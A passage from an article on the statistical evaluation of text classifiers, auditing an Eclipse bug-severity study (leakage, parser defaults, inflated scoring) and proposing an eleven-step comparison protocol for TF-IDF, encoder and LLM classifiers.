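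Four of the McNemar p-values, all involving zero-shot models, were tiny. These p-values come next:

| Comparison | Reports only one model got right | p | Multiplier | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama and the ensemble | 448 / 366 | 0.0045 | 6 | 0.027 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen and the ensemble | 384 / 319 | 0.0158 | 5 | 0.079 |
| CodeBERT and the ensemble | 373 / 309 | 0.0159 | 4 | 0.079 |

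All three would have been significant at the usual 0.05 level on their own, but only Llama's lead is still significant after the correction. In the Bangla study, the same procedure raised the p-value for Gemini and Grok from 0.035 to 0.104.

The formal tests used the ensemble, whose macro-F1 is a point lower than that of plain logistic regression. They therefore left out the best TF-IDF classifier, and statistical correction does not make up for that.

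### What these tests leave out

Two models may differ in accuracy even when a test detects no difference. By Kotawala's formula, it would take about 32,000 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy gap of 0.9 points, the gap between Llama and CodeBERT. With 2,000 reports, the smallest gap detectable with that probability is about 3.6 points. To support a claim of equality, Šuppa and Kopčan used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is reliably smaller than a margin chosen in advance. They chose two points. Llama and CodeBERT would fail such a test on macro-F1, since the data are compatible with a Llama lead of more than two points.

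The tests also treat each trained model as fixed, although retraining an encoder with a different random seed gives a different model. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained each classifier 100 times. On sentences from financial news, the F1 of the SVM, logistic regression and Naive Bayes did not vary measurably between runs. BERT's F1 had a standard deviation of 11 points across runs, while resampling the test set for a single trained BERT gave a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

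That spread is unusually large. Yuan and Zobel used one learning rate without tuning it for each model, and some runs may have failed to learn the task. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found much less variation in an encoder called Laya, which answers questions with fixed options. Two seeds differed by 2.3 points with 564 training rows, and four seeds were within about 0.1 points of one another with 2,818 rows.

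Kanatov and colleagues trained each model once. The linear classifiers would probably score the same if retrained, but CodeBERT and the fine-tuned language models might not. Llama's tendency to predict Major and Qwen's tendency to predict Critical and Trivial may be due to chance in a single training run.

The scores of prompted models also vary. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), running a language-model classifier a second time changed its macro-F1 by up to 1.8 points, while the gains the classifier was meant to demonstrate ranged from 0.3 to 2.7 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states that a larger test set does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt.

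### What the audit found

| Flaw in the Eclipse study | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|
| The original scoring program added invented correct answers | The language models |
| 8% of test reports also appeared in the training data | The TF-IDF classifiers, especially random forest and XGBoost |
| The parser turned unreadable answers into "Minor" | Unclear |
| All four classes were equally common in the test set | Probably every other trained model over fine-tuned Llama |
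| TF-IDF classifiers trained on 12,800 reports, other models on 16,000 | CodeBERT and the fine-tuned language models |
| CodeBERT's training script chose the best version by its test score | Nobody, because the final version happened to be best |

The invented answers came from the scoring program for the master's thesis the paper is based on. For every four real predictions by a language model, the program added one correct prediction that the model had never made, so an accuracy of *a* became (*a* + 0.25)/1.25. This would raise zero-shot Llama from 36.7% to 49.4%, slightly above the best TF-IDF classifier. Kanatov and colleagues discarded the old scores and recomputed everything from the real predictions.

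The duplicates came from the public data file, which contains 60,000 rows twice. Because the sampling program drew rows without checking for repeats, 159 of the 2,000 shared test reports had the same text as a training report. Removing them lowered macro-F1 by 0.5 to 3.1 points for the TF-IDF classifiers, 1.0 for CodeBERT and at most 0.7 for the language models. XGBoost correctly classified 87% of the repeated reports whose labels also matched those in the training data and 44% of the others, compared with 56% and 52% for fine-tuned Llama.

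Deleting exact copies does not always remove the overlap between training and test data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that 35% of the test items in a benchmark of scanned documents had a copy or near-copy in the training set, and that a new random split would not help because the copies occur throughout the collection. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), a similarity check removed 29% of the test records, but 30% of the rest still shared a source with training text. One class consisted of 500 original posts and 34,500 texts derived from them. Such a collection needs a split that puts all texts from one source in either the training set or the test set.

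The balanced test set also affects the ranking. Among the reports eligible for sampling, 48.6% were Major, 26.3% Critical, 18.5% Minor and 6.6% Trivial. Kanatov and colleagues reweighted each model's results to match that mix. Fine-tuned Llama's estimated macro-F1 fell only slightly, from 0.526 to 0.517, while CodeBERT's fell from 0.518 to 0.462 and fine-tuned Qwen's from 0.485 to 0.405. Models that readily label reports Trivial produce many more false positives when Trivial reports are rare.

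The published recall figures also give an estimated accuracy on the natural mix of 56.5% for Llama and 47.5% for CodeBERT. Labelling every report Major would score 48.6%. However, a researcher could adjust the probabilities from CodeBERT and logistic regression to match the new class frequencies, and the estimates do not account for that. They also exclude the "normal" reports that would make up most of a real stream.

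### Answers that match no label

The Eclipse parser first looks for a label in the requested format. If that fails, it searches the whole answer for "Critical", "Major", "Minor" and "Trivial", in that order, and takes the first one it finds. An answer such as "Minor, since nothing critical fails" would count as Critical. If the parser finds none of these words, it records Minor.

Labeling unreadable answers Minor helps a language model's score compared with counting them as errors, because about a quarter of the test reports really are Minor, but it probably hurts compared with forcing the model to choose one of the four labels. For example, an answer of "Blocker" becomes Minor, although the study counts Blocker reports as Critical. Kanatov and colleagues did not save the raw answers, so nobody can tell how many of the zero-shot models' Minor labels came from the parser. Part of the gap between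 zero-shot and fine-tuned scores may therefore come from differences in formatting. The two setups also used different versions of each model and different software to run them, so the gap does not measure the benefit of training alone.

Newer models can also fail to return valid labels. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna gave no valid label for 15.1% of Reddit posts, while Claude Sonnet 5 always gave one with the same prompt. With invalid answers counted as errors, Luna's macro-F1 was 0.667, below the 0.719 of an SVM on TF-IDF. Luna still beat the SVM on the anxiety class.

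*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) instead leaves unreadable answers out of the F1 calculation. This matters little in that study, where at most 2.7% of answers are unreadable, but at Luna's rate it would exclude about one post in seven. The parser can also cause errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that extracting answers by matching text patterns often understates a model's accuracy, even when the model mostly follows the requested format.

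### A TF-IDF win that depended on extra training data

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compared TF-IDF with Laya, the encoder in Khan and Misri's experiment. On the same 1,008 items from six tasks, TF-IDF with logistic regression scored 89.9% and fine-tuned Laya scored 84.2%. However, one Laya model handled all six tasks, while each task had its own TF-IDF classifier. The training data also differed.

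| Task | Test items | Laya's training rows for the task | TF-IDF's training rows | Laya | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets in JSON format | 58 | 233 | 233 | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Hardware failures | 82 | 544 | 544 | 96.3% | 87.8% |
| Support topics | 195 | 1,145 | 1,145 | 92.8% | 88.2% |
| Urgency | 78 | 148 | 148 | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Multilingual routing | 322 | 399 | 1,707 | 73.9% | 91.9% |
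| Human resources | 273 | 0 | 443 | 84.2% | 90.1% |

On the four tasks where both methods had the same number of rows, Laya classified about 92% of the items correctly and TF-IDF about 88%. TF-IDF leads overall because of the other two tasks, where it had far more training data.

Khan and Misri trained Laya and TF-IDF on identical rows. Laya led by 21.1 points with 143 rows and by 0.9 points with 2,818, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. A language model wrote and labelled the texts in both of these comparisons with TF-IDF, so the scores measure agreement with that model and may not carry over to messages written by people.

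TF-IDF also ran much faster, taking 1.2 milliseconds per item on one processor thread, while Laya took 132 milliseconds on eight. That is a strong argument for TF-IDF on a single fixed task with enough labels. But Laya can answer a new question without being retrained, and its 84.2% on the human resources items shows how useful that can be.

### Putting a price on mistakes

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) compared trained and prompted classifiers on the same 1,000 support tickets, which fall into eight categories. DistilBERT scored 87.9%, a linear SVM on TF-IDF 86.7% and logistic regression 84.7%. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, scored 47.7%.

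Gupta counts invalid answers as errors and reports how many there were. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B often began with a polite introduction and reached its 64-token limit before giving a label. As a result, its answers were invalid for 15.1% of tickets. Its accuracy was 25.5%, and would have been 30.0% with those tickets left out. On a sample of 200 tickets, a stricter prompt and a 128-token limit eliminated the invalid answers and raised accuracy from 24.5% to 32.0%.

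Accuracy counts all mistakes equally and doesn't account for the option of asking a person. Gupta assigns a penalty of 0 to a correctly routed ticket, 1 to a ticket that a person sorts and 5 to a wrongly routed one. If a classifier is right with probability p, the average penalty for automatic routing is 5 × (1 − p), so automatic routing is worthwhile when p is at least 0.80.

Logistic regression misrouted 15.3% of tickets in the full test set of 9,567, which cost about 0.76 per ticket. Gupta chose a threshold of 0.60 on separate calibration data and sent every ticket below it to a person. The classifier then routed 70.5% of tickets and misrouted 3.5% of the total, and the cost fell to 0.295 × 1 + 0.035 × 5 = 0.47 per ticket. The best threshold was lower than 0.80 because the classifier's probabilities were too low, and 95% of the tickets it routed went to the right place.

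The prompted models, by contrast, were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini, given examples, reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on 45.9%. After Gupta corrected the confidence scores on calibration data, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt had no ticket above 0.80, so sending every ticket to a person was cheaper. The eighth, Claude Haiku with examples, had 19.

This result does not show how language models perform in general. The trained classifiers learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the prompts contained at most 24 examples and no definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous". The four language models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. Near-identical tickets in the training and test sets do not explain the gap, because logistic regression scored 85.0% after Gupta grouped similar tickets on the same side of the split.

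### A protocol, in order

1. **Clean and freeze the split.** Remove duplicates, keep texts from the same source together, and record which documents are in each set. The Eclipse sampling program skipped the duplicate check.
2. **Match the test set to the intended use.** Draw it with the class frequencies expected in practice, adding extra examples of rare classes only if the scores are then reweighted. Equal classes may have hidden an advantage of fine-tuned Llama.
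3. **Fix the labels each method may use.** Give all trained methods the same rows, and state what the prompts contain. Unequal rows decided the *Sirius-Tiamat* result.
4. **Write down the main comparisons, the measure and the number of test documents.** Include the best baseline on validation data, and check that the test set is large enough to detect a difference that would matter. The Eclipse tests used an ensemble that was weaker than logistic regression.
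5. **Tune every method without the test set.** For the linear baseline, the 24-setting search described earlier is enough. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) warns that even the TF-IDF document frequencies must come from the training set alone. The same rule would have kept CodeBERT's training script away from the test scores.
6. **Settle the prompt, token limit and parser on validation data.** Count invalid answers as errors, report their number and save the raw text. Gupta's 64-token limit and the Eclipse parser's default both show why.
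7. **Run every method on the same test documents.** Train encoders and language models with several seeds, and repeat prompted runs if the answers vary. One training run cannot show whether Llama's preference for Major would recur.
8. **Score everything with one program.** Check that the number of scored predictions equals the number of test documents. That check would have exposed the invented answers immediately.
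9. **Report precision and recall for each class, the confusion matrix and the cost per document.** Zero-shot Llama's macro-precision hid the Critical reports it missed. If mistakes have known costs, report the expected cost as well.
10. **Test the planned differences.** Use McNemar's test for accuracy and the paired bootstrap for F1, correct for the number of comparisons, and give intervals. If several documents share a source, resample them as a group.
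11. **Release the document identifiers, raw answers, per-document predictions and scoring program.** Kanatov and colleagues released all of these except the raw answers, so a reader can run the test they left out, between fine-tuned Llama and logistic regression, without training either model again.
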